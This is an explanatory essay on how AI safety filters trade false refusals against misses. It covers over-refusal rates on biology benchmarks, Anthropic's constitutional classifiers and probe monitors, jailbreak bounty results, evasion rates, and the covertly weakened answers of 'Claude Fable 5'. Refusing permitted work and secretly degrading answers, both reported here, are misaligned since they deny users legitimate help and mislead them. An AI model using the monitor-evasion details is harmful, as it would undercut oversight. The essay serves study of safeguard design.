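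Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 hardly ever refuse benign work, but they hardly ever refuse anything else either, so their low rate of false alarms doesn't show that they can tell benign requests from harmful ones. Without the control prompts, they would look like the best choices for a biologist. Grok 4.20 has a similarly low refusal rate on benign prompts and refused every control prompt.

Fifteen prompts are a small test, though. Repeated attempts at the same prompt tend to give the same result, so 75 refusals out of 75 attempts are closer to 15 pieces of evidence than to 75. With 15 refusals out of 15, we can be 95% confident only that the miss rate on similar prompts is below about 18%. The controls can identify models with almost no safeguards, but they can't show which tier A model is safest.

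### Judging the balance

Weidener and colleagues rank the models by Youden's J, the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus the refusal rate on prompts it should answer. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. When the dual-use prompts count as the ones to refuse, Grok 4.20 comes first at 0.79, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.67, and Kimi K2.6 scores 0.04 despite refusing the most.

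But it isn't clear that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. They keep a legitimate research context, and someone designing a protein that binds a toxin may be working on an antidote. If the control prompts replace the dual-use prompts in the formula, Grok 4.20 still leads, at 0.97, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from 0.13 to 0.92. Biosecurity experts would have to judge which dual-use refusals were right, and the researchers leave that to later work.

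The comparison between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 depends less on that judgement. Both models refused all the dual-use and control prompts, but Opus 4.7 refused 77% of benign prompts, up from 33% for Opus 4.6. When each prompt is classified by the majority of its five attempts, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 refused. On this test, the extra caution produced only false alarms. It might still have helped against people who disguise harmful requests, which RefusalBench doesn't test.

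The refusals may originate outside the language model. Anthropic's service returned its refusals of the control prompts as blocked content, and 99.8% of the Claude refusals in the main test gave safety policy as the reason. Weidener and colleagues therefore interpret their results as describing Anthropic's whole service, including any separate filter, rather than the model alone. If a filter is responsible, Anthropic could fix the problem by adjusting a threshold, without retraining the model.

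### Why models refuse harmless requests

The simplest cause is wording, as with the question about killing a frozen program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version about killing a Python process, which is a running program written in the Python language. The first few words of that question could also be about killing a snake.

In RefusalBench, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of benign human proteins, 84% of requests to design enzymes based on such proteins, and every request to make them more stable. Wording alone probably doesn't explain these refusals. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the result, but they didn't test reworded prompts, so they can't rule out that words typical of each task triggered the refusals.

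Safety training can also make models more likely to refuse in general. Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two of the models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also came to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms.

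They explain this by how much training on one prompt changes a model's answer to another. If x is a harmful prompt in the training data and x′ is some other prompt, then roughly

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

K measures how similarly the two prompts affect the model's weights. If K is high, learning to refuse x also makes the model more likely to refuse x′. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, and that ordinary safety training barely changed it. More training therefore raised refusal rates for both.

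They add a stage before safety training that teaches the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, and they report fewer needless refusals with safety preserved. However, they used 250 lookalike prompts from XSTest in this stage, so the method's XSTest score doesn't measure how well it handles new prompts. The same problem could affect any model whose developers train on public benchmarks.

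How often a model refuses harmless prompts depends heavily on the mix of refusals and helpful answers in its training data. Zbib and colleagues trained five Arabic-capable models only on refusals. Three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. When the training data also included helpful answers, the best versions refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones. The best mix differed between models. One did best with 5% refusals, while another became too permissive at that level and needed 20%.

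### Prompts near the boundary

Some errors occur because a prompt's score lies close to the point where refusal begins. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied this in 23 languages with three open models. Their main finding was that the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six languages with little training data, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. In those six languages, the models also refused an average of 9.8% of harmless prompts.

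The researchers took an internal signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts in widely used languages and measured it in the others. In most cases it still separated the two well, so the models had not simply failed to detect the danger. But harmful prompts scored lower than in English, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. A threshold that suits one language can therefore be too lenient in another, even when the model ranks the prompts correctly in both.

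Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier on this internal signal and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. They strengthened the signal for prompts the classifier labelled harmful and removed it for the rest. In the six languages, refusals rose to 67.2% for harmful prompts and 12.7% for harmless ones. The harmless prompts that the models newly refused were closer to the classifier's boundary than those they still answered. The harmful prompts they still answered were also close to it.

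### What happens when the threshold moves

Chang and colleagues measured the tradeoff directly. Their system, RISA, checks a model's first response and sometimes corrects it. It scores each prompt from 0 to 1, using fixed text patterns for clear cases and a classifier that reads the model's internal state for most others. If the model answers a prompt that scores at or above an upper threshold, RISA replaces the answer with a refusal. If the model refuses a prompt that scores at or below a lower threshold, RISA has it try again.

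The researchers raised the upper threshold in steps and kept the lower one at 0.15. The table shows refusals by Llama-3.2-3B. HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer are two more sets of harmful prompts.

| Upper threshold | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, Do-Not-Answer | Harmful, XSTest | Harmless, OR-Bench | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99% | 93% | 96% | 8% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 98% | 90% | 92% | 7% | 11% |
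| 0.90 | 97% | 86% | 88% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 76% | 86% | 5% | 11% |

Each step reduced refusals of harmful prompts, while refusals of harmless ones fell by at most three points. The last step looks like a pure loss, because it cut refusals on Do-Not-Answer by ten points without cutting refusals of harmless prompts by even one.

Safety fell less than one would expect from these figures. At every threshold, two AI judges rated no more than about 1% of the responses to Do-Not-Answer unsafe, so nearly all the added answers were harmless. On HarmBench, where an answer is more likely to do damage, the unsafe share rose from 1% to 4%.

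The upper threshold had little effect on over-refusal because it controls only the refusals that RISA adds, not those the model makes by itself. Qwen3-4B refused more than half of the OR-Bench prompts even without RISA. The lower threshold had more effect on OR-Bench. With the upper threshold at 0.70, raising the lower one from 0.15 to 0.57 cut Qwen3-4B's refusals on that benchmark from 54% to 46%. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by no more than one point on any of the three sets.

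When RISA asked Qwen3-4B to reconsider 84 harmless OR-Bench prompts, the number the model refused fell by only about 18. A system can always replace an answer with a refusal, but it can't reliably do the reverse because the model may refuse again.

Zbib and colleagues found a steeper tradeoff when they varied the training instead. Raising the target refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points. For one of the five models, no version they tried reached 95%.

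### Benchmark rates and ordinary traffic

A model that refuses 55% of OR-Bench prompts can refuse a much smaller share of its users' requests. For example, if one request in 1,000 resembles an OR-Bench prompt, and the model refuses 55% of those and none of the others, it refuses about one request in 1,800.

The experiments with RISA give a rough idea of the gap. RISA raised Llama-3.2-3B's refusals on the harmless XSTest prompts from 4% to 14%, but it changed the response to only 5 of 3,153 science and mathematics exam questions and to none of 1,319 mathematical word problems. Exam questions also differ from real traffic, which includes questions about drugs, weapons and health. To find its true refusal rate, a company has to measure it on real requests, as Anthropic has done for its constitutional classifiers.

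The mix of requests also affects which model is preferable. On RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused about 18 percentage points more of the dual-use prompts than Grok 4.20, and 30 points more of the benign ones. If a protein-design service received equal numbers of both, and every dual-use request were dangerous, Claude would be the better choice if a miss were more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a miss would have to be more than about 16,600 times as bad. A benchmark can provide the error rates for this calculation, but not the share of requests that are dangerous or how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

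### Who bears the cost

The average refusal rate across all users doesn't show how unevenly refusals are distributed. Most people rarely ask anything that resembles a benchmark prompt, but a protein designer may do so all day. If one user in 1,000 designs proteins and the model refuses a third of that person's requests, the average refusal rate is only about 0.03%, assuming that everyone sends the same number of requests and no one else is refused.

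Biology laboratories increasingly use a language model to run a chain of design programs, and Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. They cite ABLE, a 2025 test of models using protein-design software, in which three of six leading models refused every task.

Biologists may not be able to avoid such a refusal by explaining their credentials and purpose. In a smaller experiment, Weidener and colleagues tried four sets of background instructions, one of which described the user as a qualified researcher doing approved work. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models they tested varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across the four sets.

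Clinicians and security staff also have ordinary reasons to ask alarming questions, such as which dose of an opioid is fatal or how a piece of malware spreads. In a 2025 test of questions about controlled substances, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

Refusal rates also vary by language. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 1% of harmless prompts in Swahili and 30% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B refused 40% of harmless prompts and 44% of harmful ones in Yoruba, so its refusals there depended little on whether a prompt was harmful. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because the AI judge tended to classify responses as refusals when people did not.

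Many Arabic speakers type Arabic in Latin letters. Zbib and colleagues converted test prompts into this form, and two of the five models they tested refused 45% and 50% of the harmless prompts. The other three refused fewer than 15%, but they also refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts. The conversion was artificial and their judge was right only 77.5% of the time on such text, so these figures are less certain than those for standard Arabic.

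All these studies count refusals, but a count doesn't measure lost work. A refusal that a user can get around by rewording the question may waste half a minute, while one that ends an overnight run may waste a day. Some users will give up on a useful project without complaining, so complaints such as those about Claude Fable 5 in 2026 leave them out. Others may switch to a model that answers. In RefusalBench, the models most willing to help with benign work include all three in tier C, so one company's excess caution may send legitimate researchers to services with almost no safeguards.

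### Safe completions

A model can reduce the harm from a false alarm by giving a partial answer instead of refusing. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training taught models to answer fully if they judged a request acceptable and to refuse otherwise. Safe-completion training instead focuses on the answer, penalising unsafe content according to its severity and rewarding safe answers for being helpful. Someone who asks a question that could help with a crime might get general information and safety advice without the operational details.

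The expected-cost rule shows what this changes. Suppose that a full answer to a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Suppose also that a partial answer costs a harmless user a quarter as much as a refusal, and that a partial answer to a harmful request does 10 units of harm instead of 99. The cheapest response then depends on the chance that the request is harmful:

| Chance that the request is harmful | Best response without partial answers | Best response with partial answers |
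|---|---|---|
| Below 0.28% | Full answer | Full answer |
| 0.28% to 1% | Full answer | Partial answer |
| 1% to 7% | Refusal | Partial answer |
| Above 7% | Refusal | Refusal |

Partial answers replace many refusals but also some full answers. The model withholds information more often because each false alarm does less damage.

The benefit of a partial answer depends on how much it reveals. If it does 50 units of harm instead of 10, partial answers are best only between about 0.5% and 1.5%. Weidener and colleagues found that nine models often gave partial answers to dual-use prompts, and only about a third of those answers mentioned a safety concern. They didn't examine how useful the answers would be to an attacker, and they note that partial answers could range from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to harmless information on a related topic.

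Training on fuller responses need not weaken safety. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared training on stock refusals with training on responses that explain why the particular request is harmful. Models learned a stock refusal within about 100 training steps, much as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence, and easily lost it during later training on harmless data. Models trained on the explanatory responses were safer before that later training and kept more of their safety after it.

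Partial answers have not replaced outright refusals in the most sensitive areas. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, refused 87% of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts outright and partially answered 7%.

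## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: a threshold set by a refusal budget

For the most dangerous topics, a company can put a separate filter around a language model instead of making the model more cautious. Anthropic does this for requests that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its filters, called constitutional classifiers, are models that score conversations with Claude and stop any that pass a threshold. Anthropic's researchers choose that threshold by deciding how many ordinary conversations the filters may interrupt, which amounts to a refusal budget.

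### Training from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, here a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what is forbidden. For example, the list for chemical weapons forbids help with producing restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each rule, and the classifiers learn from these. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples instead of asking people to label them.

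Adding the harmless examples improved the classifiers' resistance to attacks by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones more clearly. If ordinary requests get lower scores, the threshold can be lower, and the filter catches more attacks for the same number of false alarms.

Some of the caution is in the definition of harm. The classifier for incoming requests has instructions to flag any completely unintelligible dialogue, although it may be harmless. A second classifier scores the answer while Claude writes it, and cuts it off as soon as the score passes the threshold.

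### From 44% of traffic to less than 1%

Sharma and colleagues put robustness first in their initial prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak against it, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. No submitted method got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for it to be useful in a product.

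The researchers then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied data.

| Version | Rules | Refusals on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Weapons of mass destruction | About 44% of traffic |
| Revised | The same | About 1.74% of traffic |
| Revised | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

Raising the threshold alone would have reduced refusals and also let more attacks through. But on a sample of the attackers' prompts, the revised version let through fewer than the prototype did. The comparison favors the revised version, because the attackers had been working against the prototype.

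The 0.38-point increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. These classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate on a new set of automated attacks from 14% to 95%, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to answer users.

### A cap on false alarms

For the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on the longer conversations, and false alarms could reach at most 5% on single requests. On OR-Bench, the set of harmless requests that look dangerous, refusals could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

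*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) generally sets the threshold so that a classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and then measures how well the classifier withstands attacks.

Both rules cap false alarms and then reduce misses as far as possible, whereas a Neyman-Pearson rule that caps misses does the reverse. This makes designs easy to compare, because if two filters interrupt the same share of ordinary conversations, the one that stops more attacks is better, regardless of how misses are weighed against false alarms.

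The rule doesn't say what that ratio is, though. Nobody has to state how many needless refusals are as bad as one answer that helps someone build a weapon. Suppose a filter refuses 5,000 of ten million requests, or 0.05%, and catches 95% of the dangerous ones. The cost ratio at which it breaks even depends on how many dangerous requests there are:

| Dangerous requests in ten million | False alarms | Break-even cost ratio |
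|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,050 | 4 to 1 |
| 100 | 4,905 | 52 to 1 |
| 10 | About 4,990 | 525 to 1 |
| 1 | About 4,999 | 5,300 to 1 |

The real base rate is not public, but it may be very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review of exchanges by about 50,000 contractors whose biology filters had been switched off. The review flagged 1,197 transcripts. After Anthropic set aside internal and red-team use, 62 remained, and none showed clearly concerning misuse. If the review missed nothing, we can be 95% confident that the base rate among such contractors is below about one in 44 million. At that rate, the filter in the table would break even at about 23,000 to 1.

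Contractors may behave differently from the public, and the calculation leaves out people who don't try because they expect the filter to stop them. A ratio of 23,000 to 1 is easy to defend if a miss could contribute to thousands of deaths, but then it isn't obvious why the budget should be as small as 0.1%. Doubling it would add 10,000 flags per ten million conversations. If that stopped one more dangerous request, it would be worthwhile at any ratio above 10,000 to 1. Sharma and colleagues justify low false-alarm rates by the need to avoid frustrating legitimate users. That is a sensible commercial reason, but it doesn't establish how the harm of a false alarm compares with the harm of a miss.

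### Which conversations count as ordinary

The threshold that meets a cap on false alarms also depends on the harmless examples used to set it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a model's internal state. When its threshold was set only on harmless prompts with alarming words, the monitor flagged a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science that was written to look like a jailbreak. It did not flag the question when the threshold was set on a wider mix of prompts.

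WildChat is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary use, but the rates measured on it don't exactly match those in real traffic. Two of Anthropic's systems each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic. The second interrupted about half as many users as the first with the same nominal refusal budget.

The average can also hide large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on several kinds of harmless chemistry:

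| Harmless requests | Flagged by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| School and college exam questions (MMLU) | 1.50% |
| Graduate-level questions (GPQA) | 26.05% |
| Users' chemistry conversations in WildChat | 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself |

The filter could therefore block a professional chemist many times more often than the average user, even with a cap on the overall refusal rate.

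Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller ones lack the knowledge to tell difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry. If so, loosening the threshold would be a poor remedy, because it would let through dangerous requests along with difficult but harmless ones. A separate cap on refusals of scientific requests would at least make the problem visible.

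### Two stages of screening

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. They count an attack as a serious breach if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Extra computation (first design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
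| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, each a separate language model | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The second design scores each answer together with the request that led to it. It had fewer breaches and refused less real traffic than the first, although both had the same refusal budget on WildChat. The extra context improved the scores, which changing the threshold could not have done. But the second design needed 50% more computation.

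The third design saves computation by using a lightweight first stage to screen every exchange and send suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which is close to a cap on misses. They set the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, which is a cap on false alarms. False alarms in the first stage matter less because each one leads only to a second check, while misses matter more because the second stage never checks exchanges that the first one clears.

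In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. On one open model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges therefore ended in a refusal.

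The second stage averages the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the separate classifier at 0.45. This works better than using two separate classifiers because the probe's scores match a classifier's less closely than a second classifier's would. If one wrongly gives a harmless request a high score, the other is more likely to pull the average down. Averaging can also raise the score of an attack that one of them rates too low.

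At a refusal rate of 0.05%, ten million requests would produce 5,000 refusals. The 0.38% reported in 2025 would mean 38,000, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations under chemical-weapons rules. The 0.05% is the share of queries flagged during a month of real traffic, while the system ran in the background without affecting users. Some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous, so the number of false alarms may be lower than 5,000 by an unknown amount. The first row of the table is a closer comparison, with 7,300 refusals in ten million. The final design also refused more than the two before it.

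The final design needed only 3.5% as much extra computation as the first. If the first design added about 24% to Claude's own computation, as the classifiers of 2025 did, the final one added less than 1%.

The evidence on breaches is weaker than it looks in the table. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious breach in about 198,000 queries. At the first design's rate, we would expect 3.7 breaches in that many queries, but would see one or none by chance about 12% of the time. At the second or third design's rate, we would see one or none almost half the time. So the final design is probably more robust than the first, but these tests can't show that it is more robust than the other two. No attack on the final design answered all eight questions at half detail. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with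 considerable effort and automated tools.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

A filter that can stop an answer at any token has many chances to raise a false alarm. Answers in a sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged about 607 tokens. At that length, if errors were independent, keeping false alarms to 0.1% of answers would allow one false stop in about 600,000 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that a single odd token is less likely to stop a harmless answer.

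The training labels cause another problem. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If two exchanges open with the same paragraph and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the score of that opening towards one half. The same problem affected the robots whose safety labels covered whole trajectories, where training made a harmless doorway look unsafe.

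The researchers reduce this effect by giving each position in the text, t, its own weight in training:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here z̄ is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability, with positive values meaning harmful, and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. With τ set to 1, as in the paper, a position that scores 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one that scores −4. In a harmful exchange, training therefore concentrates on the passages that already look harmful and gives little weight to the innocent opening. In a harmless exchange, any passage with a high score gets most of the weight, so training strongly corrects the mistakes that would cut off a good answer.

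At the same false-alarm rate on WildChat, averaging and weighting each made the probe better at stopping a fixed set of attacks, and combining them worked best. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, a difference that again doesn't appear in the overall refusal budget.

### Milder consequences and lower thresholds

The first stage can have a low threshold because its flags do little harm, and under the expected-cost rule the same is true of any flag with mild consequences. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, which puts the threshold for refusals at 1%. If the system sends the conversation to a reviewer instead, and a needless review is a hundredth as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. However, a review that comes after the answer prevents less harm. If it prevents only a tenth as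 much as a refusal, the threshold should be about 0.1%, still lower than the 1% for refusals.

Anthropic described its own system of this kind in October 2026. As Business Today reports, Claude assesses each conversation for safety right after answering and records the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. Users don't see the assessment, which can flag a conversation for offline review but can't block it. Other safeguards still do that. On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

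If that rate applies to harmless conversations, ten million of them would produce about 100,000 false alarms, 20 times the total number of refusals under the constitutional classifiers. That many refusals would be a serious nuisance, but flags for review mostly take up reviewers' time and reduce privacy somewhat, since Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation. The 78% is of limited use because it measures agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that neither classifier flagged doesn't count as a miss.

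The added computation is under 2%, according to ABP Live, a Hindi-language news outlet. In internal security tests with no other safeguard active, attackers evaded self-assessment in 54% of cases. That would be a poor result for a system that had to stop each attack as it happened, but a review system needs to catch someone who repeatedly misuses a model only once. If the attempts were independent, the chance of evading it five times in a row would be less than 5%.

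A fallback, in which a weaker model answers a flagged prompt, is somewhere between a refusal and a review. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much wider safety margins in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how a weaker model answered some of the flagged prompts, while the system refused others outright.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that a filter makes fewer mistakes on average if it reasons about a request before judging it, but not when false alarms have to be rare. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to classify text as safe or unsafe, and tested it with and without written reasoning.

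| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Unsafe items caught with 1% false alarms | 40.0% | 13.8% |

At the ordinary threshold, the reasoning version wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe items, which is far too many for most products. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms to 1% made it miss most unsafe items.

Reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. In one example, a user made a harmless request for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The model first gave the request a 9% chance of being unsafe. As it wrote about how such a video might attract people vulnerable to scams, its estimate rose to 99%. When a mistake scores as high as a correct detection, no threshold can exclude the mistake without also excluding the detection.

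Asking models to state their confidence as a number didn't solve the problem. With false alarms limited to 1%, QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, caught no unsafe items on several test sets when scored this way. The stated numbers take only a few distinct values, so a small change in the threshold can change the classification of many items at once. Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning worked better. At 1% false alarms, QwQ-32B caught 51.8% of false statements without reasoning, 39.2% with it and 58.0% with the average.

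Even this 1% is ten times Anthropic's budget on WildChat, so the experiments don't cover the rates its classifiers have to meet. Still, they show that a filter's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its performance under a strict cap.

### Keeping answers away from the threshold

The language model's training also affects how often the filter makes mistakes. Developers often train a model to avoid being filtered, but this can leave many of its answers just below the threshold, where mistakes in both directions are common. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) proposes Boundary Guidance, which trains the model to give answers that the filter can classify with confidence.

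Let t be the filter's probability that an answer is unsafe, τ the threshold, and u the value of the answer to the user. A miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs λ, so the cost ratio is 1/λ. The expected value of an answer is then

$$\begin{cases} u-t & \text{if } t<\tau \text{ (the user sees it)}\\ -(1-t)\lambda & \text{if } t\ge\tau \text{ (the filter blocks it)}\end{cases}$$

Suppose u and λ are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5. An answer with a 5% chance of being unsafe is worth 0.95, and one with a 45% chance is worth 0.55. The filter blocks answers above the threshold, and value is lowest just above it, where a blocked answer is most likely to be harmless. An answer with a 55% chance of being unsafe is worth −0.45, while one with a 95% chance is worth −0.05 because blocking it was almost certainly right.

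Ball and Haupt don't know how the harms of the two errors compare, so they treat them as equally bad and suggest that companies with better information use their own values. They trained four open models with a reward for helpfulness and for distance from the threshold, then had GPT-4.1 score the answers that passed the filter.

| Model | Helpfulness, before and after | Harmfulness, before and after |
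|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13, 2.26 | 0.27, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72, 2.75 | 0.19, 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63, 2.66 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77, 2.71 | 0.14, 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models. Helpfulness rose by a statistically significant amount for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma, while the changes for the other two could be due to chance. When the researchers removed the reward for helpfulness, the smallest model began to refuse nearly everything, which is about as far from the threshold as an answer can be, and its helpfulness score fell to 1.40. The three larger models lost no helpfulness without that reward.

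The method's main reward can favor unsafe answers, which matters if the filter ever fails. It adds t, the filter's rating of how unsafe an answer is, to the answer's score when t is at least 0.5 and subtracts it otherwise. An answer rated certainly unsafe thus earns a full point more than an equally helpful one rated certainly safe. This does little harm while the filter blocks the unsafe answer, but the tests always kept the filter in place, so they don't show whether the models themselves became safer.

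## Claude Fable 5: a deliberately wide safety margin and its reduction, June to November 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it accepted many more false alarms than before. In earlier tests, its constitutional classifiers had refused about 0.05% of real traffic, while Fable 5's safeguards interrupted up to 5% of sessions. The two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times the earlier rate.

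### Most biology goes to a weaker model

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic explained at launch that Fable 5's extra classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. A flagged request triggers a **fallback**, in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice.

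In biology and chemistry, Anthropic diverted most requests, including harmless ones. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than models built specifically for work on proteins. Gene therapy uses such viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

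The 5% is an average over all users. Someone who used Fable 5 only for biology would have received answers from Opus 4.8 nearly every time.

### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also had safeguards against helping people build frontier language models, the most advanced kind. At first, users were not told when these safeguards took effect. If someone asked for help with the infrastructure for training such a model, for example, Fable 5 still answered, but less well. The safeguards could rewrite the prompt, adjust the model's internal signals or make small changes to its weights. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page safety document that accompanied the model. It said it added the safeguards because faster progress at other companies could produce equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

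The usual figure for the share of traffic affected is 0.03%, which matches the original wording that Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted within hours of the release. Anthropic also expected the effects to fall mainly on fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent a typical amount of traffic, the safeguards would have weakened about three in ten of their answers. Both percentages are Anthropic's estimates, and outsiders could not check them because users could not tell which answers the safeguards had weakened. Neither includes the much more common fallbacks on biology and cybersecurity.

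Many AI researchers objected. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters could be frustrating but were consistent, while the hidden ones did damage. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

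Late on 10 June, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. Its defence of the original design, which the blogger thezvi quotes in full in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was that people can see which requests trigger a visible safeguard and reword them until one gets through. The classifier then has to cover more ground, so it raises more false alarms. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because people can't learn from its responses how to avoid it. Anthropic now called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that visible safeguards would mean more false alarms until it had improved the classifiers. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated 11 June, describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

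Anthropic's point about probing is sound, but it covers only the number of false alarms, not the harm each one does. At 0.03%, the hidden limits would affect 3,000 requests in ten million. If a visible version had to flag ten times as many, the hidden version would be better only if each of its false alarms did less than ten times as much harm as a visible one. A visible fallback may waste a minute, and the user can reword the question, switch to another model or report the mistake. A researcher who receives a secretly weakened answer may spend a day looking for the fault, or publish a test of Fable 5 that actually measured the weakened answers. Because nobody would report the mistake, Anthropic would also lose the complaints it uses to correct its classifiers.

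Hidden limits also affect people whose requests never trigger them. thezvi points out that users might worry about 3% of their queries even if the limits affect only 0.03%. At those rates, users would have reason to doubt about a hundred answers for each one that was weakened.

Anthropic limited some of these skills in Fable 5.2, released in November, during training. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the model is about as good as Opus 5.5 at tasks such as improving language model architectures, though it is stronger elsewhere. If a model lacks a skill, no classifier is needed to block it and there are no false alarms, but users with harmless purposes lose the skill too.

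### Suspension, and a stricter return

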